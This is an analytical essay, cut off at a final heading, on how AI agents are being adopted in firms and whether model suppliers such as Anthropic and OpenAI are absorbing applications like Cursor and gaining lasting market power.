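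Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading a task meant completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind this estimate, so the estimate deserves less weight than a count of finished tasks would.

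### Running applications

A claims office may handle thousands of cases a day, but each case is short and mostly separate from the others. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. An agent with a modest time horizon can therefore run a large operation if the individual cases are simple, as Allianz's automation of pet-insurance claims shows.

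Reliability matters more when an agent runs an application. An agent that is right 98 percent of the time will make about 20 mistakes in a thousand claims. If an employee has to reread all thousand to find them, the agent has saved little work. If the agent can mark a hundred doubtful claims that include nearly all of its mistakes, the employee has a tenth as much to read. A time horizon at 99 percent reliability would often be the most useful figure for running an application, but METR does not publish one because measuring it would require many more tasks.

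OpenAI has tried agents on both building and running AI systems. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents passed 79 percent of the company's checks on training runs, the long computations that produce new models. They failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Agents seem better at monitoring a process for problems than at designing its difficult parts, but two categories of work at one company are too few to establish a general rule.

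Agents have also taken over some internal support. Several OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work, according to Fortune (2026). At Anthropic, Claude has diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. That decision might take the engineer a minute, but it keeps a person responsible for the change.

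Most evidence from outside the software industry comes from individual companies' accounts, such as Allianz's. Companies have more reason to publish their successes than their abandoned projects, so these accounts show that agents can run certain applications but give little idea of how often they do.

### Inventing uses

For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that comes close to invention. METR staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

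One likely reason is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when it succeeds, which works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction or product was a good idea, and people may still disagree afterwards, so training on such problems gives much slower and noisier feedback.

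Agents contribute original ideas when the goal is already clear. OpenAI's researchers told interviewers that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's programming agent, had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. The interviewees also complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop". AI may also be speeding up AI research as a whole, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative on this.

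Finding a better way to train a model is different from seeing that a model could do a job nobody has given it. Cowork is a good example of the second kind of invention. Anthropic made Claude Code for programmers, who began using it for other things, such as organising files and preparing documents. The company noticed and built Cowork around these uses. Claude wrote the code for Cowork, but Claude Code's users had found the application, much as Crocker-Wheeler's customers found savings that the motor salesmen had not promised.

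A stricter test would give an agent only a goal. *An Economy of AI Agents* quotes AI executive Mustafa Suleyman's example of a person who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million in a few months on a retail website. The agent would have to find something worth selling, set up the business and run it. Results on programming tasks or insurance claims do not show that current agents could do this reliably.

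Building prototypes quickly could partly make up for poor judgement. As Bresnahan argued, people often see an invention's uses only once it exists. If an agent can make a working prototype in a day, a firm can try twenty ideas instead of debating which is best. Each trial may still take months, because customers and employees have to use the product before anyone learns whether it helps. Agents could therefore increase the number of applications that people try well before the agents can tell which are worth trying.

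### What people still supply

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose whether to release a system. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

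Model suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ forward-deployed engineers, a job title that the software company Palantir made popular, to help customers use their models. These engineers work closely with a customer's staff, learn how a procedure works in practice, connect the model to the right databases and write tests for its output. This is co-invention by the supplier's employees, like the work of Detroit Edison's engineers when they fitted motors to factory machines. If models could adapt themselves to a new business, suppliers would have little reason to pay for this work.

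Their presence can also support the opposite forecast. An engineer who has set up a claims system for one insurer can reuse much of the design for the next, whereas the co-invention that Bresnahan and Greenstein studied was hard to reuse. It would be useful to compare how many engineer-days a supplier needs for its first insurer and its tenth. A steep fall would mean that the supplier was turning its customers' co-invention into a standard product, while a small fall would mean that co-invention was still hard to reuse.

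Some of the information agents need is written down, but they cannot access it, as when an agent handling an insurance claim cannot open the policy. A customer's records are often spread over several old systems, and the companies that sell those systems may not want to share the records. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging service, so that other companies' software could no longer copy customers' messages in bulk. A better model does not remove this obstacle, just as improving a telephone attachment did not get AT&T to connect it.

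Other knowledge has never been written down. An experienced claims handler may know which repair shop exaggerates its bills, or which rule the department quietly ignores. METR's comparison with people new to a project leaves out this advantage of experienced staff. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares the problem to an incomplete contract, in which the parties cannot specify in advance what should happen in every case. A human employee fills the gaps with a sense of what the employer would want, but the employer has less basis for predicting how an agent will fill them.

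Firms also remain responsible for what their AI systems do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but a firm that expects to pay for its agents' errors has a reason to keep an employee checking their work at the end of the process, even when they are usually right. That reason weakens as agents make fewer mistakes and is weakest where each mistake costs little, which helps explain why insurers began with claims for spoiled food and pets.

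### Quick purchase, slow reorganisation

Businesses have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8 percent in 2023. Electric motors took about three decades to become dominant in American factories. However, the motor figures measure the share of work done by electricity, while Eurostat counts a business as an AI user even if it uses AI for only one small purpose.

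Agents are now spreading beyond programmers. Among OpenAI's business customers, the number of people using Codex each week has grown 108-fold in legal departments since February and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. Such multiples are easy to reach in departments that started with very few users. The figures also don't show whether a new user is a lawyer asking an agent to compare two contracts or one whose department has redesigned all its work around agents.

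*The 6x Gap* summarises a survey OpenAI published in December 2025, covering 9,000 workers at about a hundred companies. The typical employee reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. The heaviest users, in the same organisations and with the same tools, reported saving more than ten hours a week. People who used AI for seven kinds of task saved five times as much time as those who used it for four. The survey does not prove that wider use caused the larger savings, because enthusiastic workers may have had more work that suited AI to begin with.

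Time saved by one employee may not make the whole company more productive. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The survey came before most of the improvement in agents during 2026, but in November of that year the economist Jason Furman still called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

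Such figures fit the electrical precedent, in which motors were common in factories well before productivity growth picked up, but they would also fit a technology that never produced a large gain. Stronger evidence for a delay comes from places where people have already reorganised their work, and OpenAI's research staff are among the best examples. In October the typical researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to The Rundown AI. Each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day on average, and more than two thirds of researchers regularly had at least four running at once. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents.

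At those prices, a year of working days would cost about $600,000 per researcher, which few other employers would pay. Falling prices will probably remove much of this obstacle. The benefit to OpenAI is less clear. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had much more computing power, and eWeek points out that OpenAI has not shown that extra agent time produces an equal increase in scientific output. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its code.

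The claim that a general-purpose technology spreads slowly is therefore already wrong about purchase, because a company can subscribe to a model in an afternoon and needs no new building. It remains plausible about reorganisation, where agents have reduced the work of programming much more than the work of deciding who should do what. It is hard to judge from existing statistics how fast the work of deciding will shrink. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that there are no global data on which tasks firms delegate to AI, what its errors cost or how often people override it. Surveys that count AI users cannot fill that gap, because they do not separate firms where an agent runs a department from firms where it corrects spelling.

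## Are AI companies taking over the applications built on their models?

In programming, AI companies are largely taking over the applications built on their models. Anthropic released its own coding agent in February 2025, and within about a year and a half more professional developers used it at work than any other tool of its kind. The best-known independent alternative now belongs to a company that trains its own models. In law, finance and most other fields, AI companies have announced many products, but there is much less evidence that customers have moved to them.

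### Claude Code and Cursor

Cursor, from the start-up Anysphere, is a code editor with agents that can write, review and reorganise a program. Users could choose models from several suppliers, but Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes it as running largely on Anthropic's. Windsurf, a competing coding tool, also offered Claude. Anthropic began competing with some of its best customers when it launched Claude Code.

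The available market shares come from different dates and measure different things. In December 2025 the research firm CB Insights put annual revenue from coding agents at about $4.2 billion, according to AI Info Trend's *Who Dominates the $4.2B Coding AI Agent Market?* Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor each had about 24 percent, or roughly $1 billion, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had a similar share. Anthropic had caught up with Cursor in ten months.

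JetBrains (2026), which sells its own programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Ninety percent used coding agents at work at least weekly. Claude Code was by far the most widely used tool, with twice the use of Copilot. Amplifying (2026) counted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in public GitHub projects. In one week, 1.9 million carried Claude Code's marker, compared with 286,000 for OpenAI's Codex and 107,000 for Cursor's agents. This count exaggerates the gap across the whole market, because most companies keep their code private and a programmer who accepts Cursor's suggestions while typing may leave no marker.

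Cursor still kept growing, and by June 2026 its annualised revenue from businesses was about $2.6 billion, well over twice the December figure. Up to then, Claude Code had taken a large part of a fast-growing market without reducing Cursor's sales.

Cursor did have a cost disadvantage against Anthropic, because it had to buy tokens from suppliers such as Anthropic, while Anthropic only had to cover the cost of running its own models. Texas Instruments had much the same advantage over Bowmar in calculators. In 2025 Cursor moved most of its customers to usage-based pricing, and large bills followed at renewal. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consultancy that had paid about $200,000 for a year. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, and the consultancy bargained it down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi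 faced a fivefold increase, and its chief digital officer said, "I get a better deal with Claude Code."

Customers have good reason to say such things while negotiating, and the consultancy seems to have stayed with Cursor. The consultancy's spending is better evidence. It expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2025. That is forty times what it agreed to pay Cursor, though some of the money may be for other uses of Claude.

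### Why suppliers cut developers off

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service without Anthropic's approval. Brookings points out that this restriction could cover almost any coding, legal or financial application that Anthropic decides to compete with. The equivalent clauses from Google and OpenAI refer only to competing models.

In 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI as well, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor while developing its own models.

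Brookings suspects that Anthropic also wanted to clear the way for Claude Code, which it was then starting to sell to the businesses Windsurf was targeting. This may be partly right, but Cursor was a more important competitor to Claude Code than Windsurf, and Anthropic was still supplying it in January 2026, almost a year after Claude Code's launch. All three cut-offs involved a company that trained rival models or was about to buy the customer. The stated reason explains this pattern better than a general plan to shut out coding tools would.

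Such a policy still hurts independent developers. Other model suppliers are among the buyers most likely to pay a high price for a successful application, but a start-up that runs on Claude is worth less to OpenAI if the start-up would lose access to Claude after the sale.

A newer restriction may go further. *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises a report in The Information, reports that Anthropic released a Mythos model in June 2026 and said it would degrade the model's performance when customers used it to develop their own AI software or hardware. This would be full foreclosure if "AI software" includes ordinary applications, but if the term covers only the training of rival models, the restriction is a new way to enforce an old rule.

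### SpaceX buys Cursor

Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. In April, SpaceX said it had the right to either buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to AP's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). It completed the purchase on August 14, paying in shares. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, calculates that the price valued Cursor's maker, Anysphere, at $60 billion, or about 23 times its annualised revenue.

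Cursor had been training its own models, which could have made it less dependent on suppliers, but it said that a shortage of computing power had held it back. SpaceX had the computing power and wanted the application partly for its data. SpaceX said in its stock market prospectus that AI coding produces structured information and rapid feedback that are useful for training models. The two companies released a jointly trained model, Grok 4.5, in July and another in August.

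Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract also gave it only a limited time to cancel after the sale.

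OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the deadline when it arrived, then announced a new agreement on December 2. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also has stronger protections around how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. OpenAI seems to have been more concerned about a rival training on its outputs than about the rival offering its models in an editor.

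Cursor would probably have survived being cut off by OpenAI. Grok 4.5 was already available on all of Cursor's plans, and OpenAI had said that users could still connect to its models with their own accounts. Brookings had argued in March that refusing to supply a rival works only when the rival has no other supplier. OpenAI would also have lost a way to reach the many programmers who used Cursor.

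The purchase absorbed Cursor, but on much better terms than Bowmar got from Texas Instruments. Cursor's owners received shares worth tens of billions of dollars, and its customers kept their choice of models. Xu and colleagues' analysis suggests also checking whether the merged company uses its rivals' models or steers people towards its own, but the agreement is too new to tell.

### Law, finance and the fall in software shares

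In February 2026 Anthropic released specialised tools for legal and financial work, mostly as plug-ins for Claude Cowork. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell software and information to professionals in these fields, fell significantly. Brookings thinks the sell-off was probably an overreaction. It argues that most law firms and financial companies will not write their own critical software and will still want an outside company to monitor and check whatever they use.

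A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can fall a long way before any customer leaves. Suppose investors come to see a one-in-five chance that an AI company will take half of a software firm's future profits. The firm's shares should then fall about 10 percent, even if every customer renews that year. The sell-off is good evidence that investors took the threat seriously, but evidence that AI companies are absorbing applications would have to come from renewals and revenue.

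On May 5 Anthropic launched ten ready-made finance agents for tasks such as preparing investment pitches, checking customers' identities and closing the monthly accounts. It released Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business the same month. By June, The Information had listed 13 such specialised tools, starting with Claude Code. It also reported that Anthropic used to warn customers before launching a product that might compete with theirs, but no longer always did.

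OpenAI has both built and bought applications. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes a "spree" of acquisitions in coding, personal finance and health technology. Google has put its Gemini models into Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and is also buying application companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler want rules against discrimination by suppliers, but do not object to suppliers building applications.

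These launches and purchases show where AI companies want to compete, but not whether the products sell. Intel launched digital watches too, and they failed. Outside coding, there is little public evidence of customers leaving an independent application for a model supplier's. That may change quickly, since most of the specialised tools are only months old and large companies often sign software contracts for a year or more.

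### How software companies are responding

The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday have offered new discounts on AI products to customers tired of changes in pricing. Discounts reduce revenue even when no customer leaves, so counting only lost customers would understate the damage.

Others stress advantages that a general supplier would struggle to copy. Application developers told The Information that their products fit the way an industry works, meet its requirements for monitoring AI systems, and let customers choose among models. The last advantage is already weakening. In October 2026 Google launched an agent for office work that picks a model for each job, for now either Gemini or Claude. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that whoever makes this choice for a business controls the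 relationship with that business. Grok Build also offers competitors' models, so customers no longer have to buy from an independent company to get a choice.

Established software companies are better protected because of the records they hold. Vishal Singh, a co-founder of the Indian start-up Rayform AI, expects products such as Salesforce to survive, with agents working on top of them. In his example, reported in MK's *AI agents are changing SaaS*, a salesperson no longer opens five programs and copies information between them, because an agent checks the customer's record, drafts the message, updates the ticket and asks for approval. The company that stores the record is still needed, but a product that only puts a convenient screen around one narrow task is in more danger.

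A software company that keeps its customers' records may still lose income from them. Many software companies charge for each employee who uses the program, and a business whose agents do most of the work in it may need fewer accounts. The software company could charge for the agents' access instead, or sell its own agent. Anthropic's Claude already works inside Microsoft's Excel and PowerPoint, so a program and the agent that uses it can come from different companies.

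### What independent developers still have

The most common spending figures come from investors with a stake in the result. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that Dataconomy calls a major investor in Anthropic, estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. Brookings treats the $37 billion as payment for access to models, as do Ramzanali and Wheeler, but Menlo classed $19 billion of it, more than half, as spending on applications.

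Menlo Ventures also counted at least ten AI products with over $1 billion in annual recurring revenue and fifty with over $100 million. Access to suppliers' own models leads the list, which also includes products in sales, customer support, healthcare and law. These numbers are weaker evidence against absorption than they first seem, because Menlo defines applications as products for users that run on AI models, which includes ChatGPT and Claude Code as well as Cursor. Independent developers' share of the $19 billion would be a much better measure.

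At the model level, investors disagree about who leads but agree that the market is concentrated. Menlo's estimate for the end of 2025, which Brookings cites, gives Anthropic 40 percent of business spending, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another venture capital firm, gives OpenAI about 56 percent. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* appears to draw on the same survey, and reports that chief information officers expected OpenAI to hold 53 percent in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 percent each. The three companies' combined share is 88 percent in Menlo's estimate and 89 percent in the chief information officers' forecast.

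Three suppliers is a small number, but customers use several of them. According to EMARKETER, 81 percent of the chief information officers had at least three families of models in testing or production, up from 68 percent a year earlier. Testing a model costs little, so this does not prove that they could move important work from one model to another in a week, but most of them would not have to start from nothing.

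Open-weight models had a small share of business use in mid-2025. In a survey by Menlo Ventures (2025), Meta's Llama had 9 percent and the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1 percent. Start-ups seem to use them more, though the evidence here is one investor's impression and not a count. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z quoted by Brookings, estimated an 80 percent chance that a start-up seeking his firm's support was using a Chinese open-weight model.

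Open-weight models matter more than their low share suggests, because a supplier has to keep its prices down if its customers could switch to them. Patience makes this argument about Meta, which released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, and Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far. But three days earlier, Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. Developers who rely on open weights depend on companies continuing to give away models close to their best.

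Many customers do not need the best model. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces July figures that the payment company Ramp drew from its business customers' bills. Claude Fable 5 accounted for 8 percent of spending on Anthropic's models, and the cheaper Opus 4.8 for 28 percent. A developer that lost access to a supplier's most advanced model could still serve much of the market.

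Suppliers also depend on their largest customers. According to a Wall Street Journal report on Anthropic's draft prospectus, cited by Patience, two customers provided about a fifth of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Customers that large have bargaining power over access that a start-up with ten employees lacks.

AI companies have had less success controlling how other companies' applications reach customers. OpenAI let outside companies offer plug-ins inside ChatGPT in 2023 and closed the programme about a year later. Its GPT Store, which opened in January 2024 with customised versions of ChatGPT, does not seem to have become a major source of income for developers. Apple and Google can charge commission on many sales made through phone apps because people usually install apps from their stores. But most AI applications still reach businesses through their makers'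 own websites and sales staff. This protects developers from one kind of control, but an AI company that cannot profit from a store has more reason to build the applications itself.

### Customers who write their own software

An independent developer can lose business to its model supplier or to customers who use agents to write a replacement for its product. The developer's accounts might look the same in both cases, but the effects on market concentration are very different.

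Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a program, and the program's developer spends $200,000 of that on tokens from a model supplier. The developer loses the $1 million whether the customer switches to the supplier's own version or builds a replacement. If the supplier sells its version for $800,000, its revenue from this customer quadruples, and it may also learn how the customer works. If the customer instead builds and maintains a replacement with $300,000 of tokens and $300,000 of staff time, the supplier's revenue rises by only half. The customer saves $400,000, decides what the program does, and could later switch to another supplier or an open-weight model.

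Evidence on customers' own software is weaker than the evidence on coding tools. The McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite counted respondents who had skipped a software purchase, but a skipped purchase could be anything from a $50 subscription to a company-wide accounting system. Some respondents might not have bought the software anyway.

In coding, some customers are replacing part of what both Cursor and Anthropic sell. Constantin reports that companies have turned to open-source harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent, and have cut their AI coding bills by as much as 97 percent, though a saving that large is probably far from typical. Open-source harnesses are still a real alternative to AI companies absorbing the applications, because a company that controls its own harness can send easy work to a cheap model and change suppliers without retraining its programmers.

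Companies that sell coding tools have probably lost more business so far to model suppliers than to customers who build their own tools. Claude Code's growth is much larger than anything documented for home-made tools. For other software, the reverse could easily be true. A model supplier has little reason to build a scheduling program for one hospital, but the hospital's own staff might build it in a week with an agent. Suppliers have more reason to build products that thousands of companies need in nearly the same form, such as contract review tools.

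The two kinds of loss are connected, since many of the customers who write their own software do it with Claude Code or Codex. A company can gain control over its programs while becoming more dependent on the AI company whose agent maintains them. That dependence will be weaker if another supplier's agent can take over the code, which any company can test before it cancels its old software.

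## Can AI companies turn this into lasting market power?

A model supplier grows by taking customers from independent developers, but to earn lasting profits it needs market power, meaning it can keep prices well above costs without losing customers. In July 2026 Narayanan and Kapur argued that AI companies have little market power when they sell raw model output, and that this gives them a strong reason to move into applications, where they could gain a lot of it. Some other analysts think the profits will go to chipmakers and the firms that use AI, while others think model suppliers can keep high margins while selling only their models.

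### Why interchangeable models should sell at cost

Narayanan and Kapur base the historical part of their argument on their survey of six capital-intensive industries, where high early profits were a poor guide to later profits. American railroads returned an estimated 15 percent a year on capital through 1860, counting indirect returns, because demand exceeded capacity. Capacity later caught up, and many railroads went bankrupt. Airlines typically keep only 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as net profit, which is often less than their cost of capital.

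Cloud companies escaped thin margins by becoming more like software companies, which have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. A customer that leaves a cloud may have to rewrite programs that use that cloud's special services, pay a fee to move its data out, and give up a discount for promising to spend a certain amount. Narayanan and Kapur conclude from the cloud companies and TSMC, which has a near-monopoly in advanced chips, that an infrastructure company needs either software-like lock-in or very few competitors to avoid thin margins. Because Kshirsagar attributes much of the same history to regulation, Narayanan and Kapur also give a theoretical reason to expect thin margins.

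Suppose two suppliers sell identical models, and each spends $2 to produce a million tokens and charges $10. If one cuts its price to $9, every customer moves to it, and the other must go below $9 to win them back. The undercutting stops only at $2, the marginal cost, or the cost of producing one more unit. Two competitors are therefore enough to eliminate the profit, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox. Neither recovers what it spent on training, because that money is already spent and does not affect the cost of the next token.

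Narayanan and Kapur think model access fits this theory unusually well. At least three suppliers make similar leading models, none has a local monopoly, and customers can switch easily. Hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see how similar the models are, and routing software can send the same request to any supplier. Methods spread quickly, so the suppliers have similar costs. Suppliers would struggle to keep prices high by tacit agreement, because customers could turn to slightly weaker models. Apple, by contrast, keeps its margins high by selling qualities that are hard to measure, such as the sense that its products just work.

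### The sum behind the buildout

Suppliers could try to make up for thin margins by selling enormous volumes. Narayanan and Kapur test this with a rough calculation. Companies may invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years, they would need $0.8–1.6 trillion a year in profit. At a net margin of 5 percent, which is higher than airlines earn, that would require $16–32 trillion in annual revenue. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output.

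This probably overstates the problem. Net profit is what remains after all costs, which normally include depreciation, the cost of equipment as it is gradually used up. An industry that also had to repay its investment out of net profit would be paying for its data centres twice. If depreciation makes up half of all costs, an investment of $4 trillion spread over five years means $0.8 trillion of depreciation and $1.6 trillion of total costs a year. With a 5 percent margin, annual revenue would have to be about $1.7 trillion, or $3.4 trillion for an investment of $8 trillion.

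That is only about a tenth of Narayanan and Kapur's figure, but their conclusion mostly holds. The industry would earn about $84 billion a year on $4 trillion of investment, a return of roughly 2 percent, which few investors would accept. Suppliers would still have a strong reason to look for higher margins elsewhere.

### High margins while computing is scarce

So far, customers have paid far more for tokens than it costs to produce them. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in the early months of 2026. At 70 percent, customers pay more than three times the cost of running the model, though the supplier still has to pay for training and research. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, but Nishball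 and colleagues think its margin on them still rose because newer chips and better software reduced costs even more.

Nishball and colleagues give two reasons why competition will not eliminate these margins. First, customers will pay extra for the best models because open-weight models remain noticeably worse at real office work. Second, computing power is so scarce that no supplier can serve the whole market, which is a condition for the Bertrand result. A supplier has little reason to cut its price to $9 if it lacks the chips to serve the customers it would win. Nishball and colleagues know the demand at first hand because their firm, SemiAnalysis, spends about 30 percent as much on tokens as on its employees' pay, though few other firms come close to that share.

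The accounts Anthropic published in preparation for going public show that scarcity is also expensive for the supplier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter. But the adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent. With those items included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. One main cause was $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Such computing costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, so part of what customers paid because of the shortage went to the owners of the chips.

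Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or roughly 3.5 percent of the quarter's revenue. Prices therefore came under some pressure but did not collapse towards cost.

Anthropic's revenue is harder to divide between models and applications. Most of it came from token consumption and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But Narayanan and Kapur point out that a supplier can charge by the token for a finished product as well as for raw model output. The token revenue could therefore include a lot from work done in Claude Code.

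Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end, but they predict thin margins only after progress slows and the industry matures. They give no date, so a few quarters of high margins cannot refute them. Prices will be a fair test only once suppliers have spare computing power. If margins stay this high for several years after that, Nishball and colleagues will have been right about lasting market power as well as the shortage.

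### Profits for chipmakers and for users

In a May 2026 essay for Silicon Continent, the economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo described AI model companies as caught between customers who can switch instantly and suppliers that each have a monopoly in their own layer of the supply chain. They used TSMC's N3 production process as an example. AI chips made up 9 percent of N3's output in 2025, and one projection puts their share at 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, are therefore in a good position to collect the profits.

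But these companies have not charged all they could. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the companies are keeping prices down to help the market grow, while Nishball and colleagues call TSMC's restraint a strategic mistake. Either way, some of the model suppliers' profit depends on what their own suppliers charge. If TSMC and Nvidia raised prices sharply, Anthropic might keep less of its revenue even if its customers paid the same amount.

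Model suppliers also have to keep spending to stay ahead. Silicon Continent cites an estimate that the cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It compares the suppliers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue in staying ahead of competitors and needed a rescue by 1980.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the rest of the profit to go to organisations that put AI to good use. A tax authority, for example, can already use a model to find suspicious returns. But it must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a slightly better model helps little with that. Starting in 2009, the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later physicians were spending about half their day completing them. The scarce skill is reorganising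 work, and the need for this same co-invention held back the move from mainframes.

Narayanan and Kapur largely agree that profits will go to implementation, but they object to the assumption that model suppliers will stay out of it. If a supplier's engineers and agents do the reorganising, the supplier may be paid for that too. Garicano and Saa-Requejo allow for a related exception, in which suppliers could gain a lasting lead by learning from use, as Google did in search, where more searches produced better results. They consider coding a possible case but doubt that machine-tool manufacturing is one, because the manufacturers keep control of their own data.

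### How price wars can leave few competitors

Low prices today do not rule out a concentrated market later. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found that competition among model suppliers looked close to Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until price falls to marginal cost. OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead in September 2023, but a year later 14 companies had models that outperformed its original version. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Even so, the paper found a strong tendency towards concentration because of the industry's costs.

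Training a model is a large fixed cost, and running it is comparatively cheap, so the average cost falls as a supplier gains customers. The same model can also edit text, check programs and plan holidays, which lets the supplier spread its training costs over many industries. If every supplier charges only the running cost, none recovers the cost of training. Eventually some leave the market or sell themselves, and the rest can raise prices.

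Suppose customers pay a total of $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models they use, and each supplier must spend $20 billion a year to stay among the leaders. The market can then support three leaders. If the cost of staying in the lead triples to $60 billion while the revenue left after running costs only doubles to $120 billion, the market can support only two. Korinek and Vipra could not say which would grow faster. The calculation also assumes that the leaders have stopped undercutting each other, since otherwise they would have nothing left to cover training.

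Some of the forces that created earlier technology giants are weaker in AI. A person who uses ChatGPT gains little when someone else starts using it, while a social network is useless without other members. User data can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra did not consider it the main source of better quality. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that companies with less data can catch up if each additional piece of data is worth much less than the last.

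They were more concerned about a feedback loop in which a supplier uses its best internal model to build the next one faster than its competitors can. This would be self-application in the supplier's own industry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that such a loop is the company's core business plan and that it would lose to rivals without one. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in November to the risks it must disclose to investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

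Faster progress gives a supplier market power only if its competitors speed up less. In 2026, the lead did not appear to be compounding. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' disappointment with several of its models and to the quality of OpenAI's Astra. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that any supplier will pull so far ahead that ordinary competition stops mattering.

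### What could keep customers from leaving

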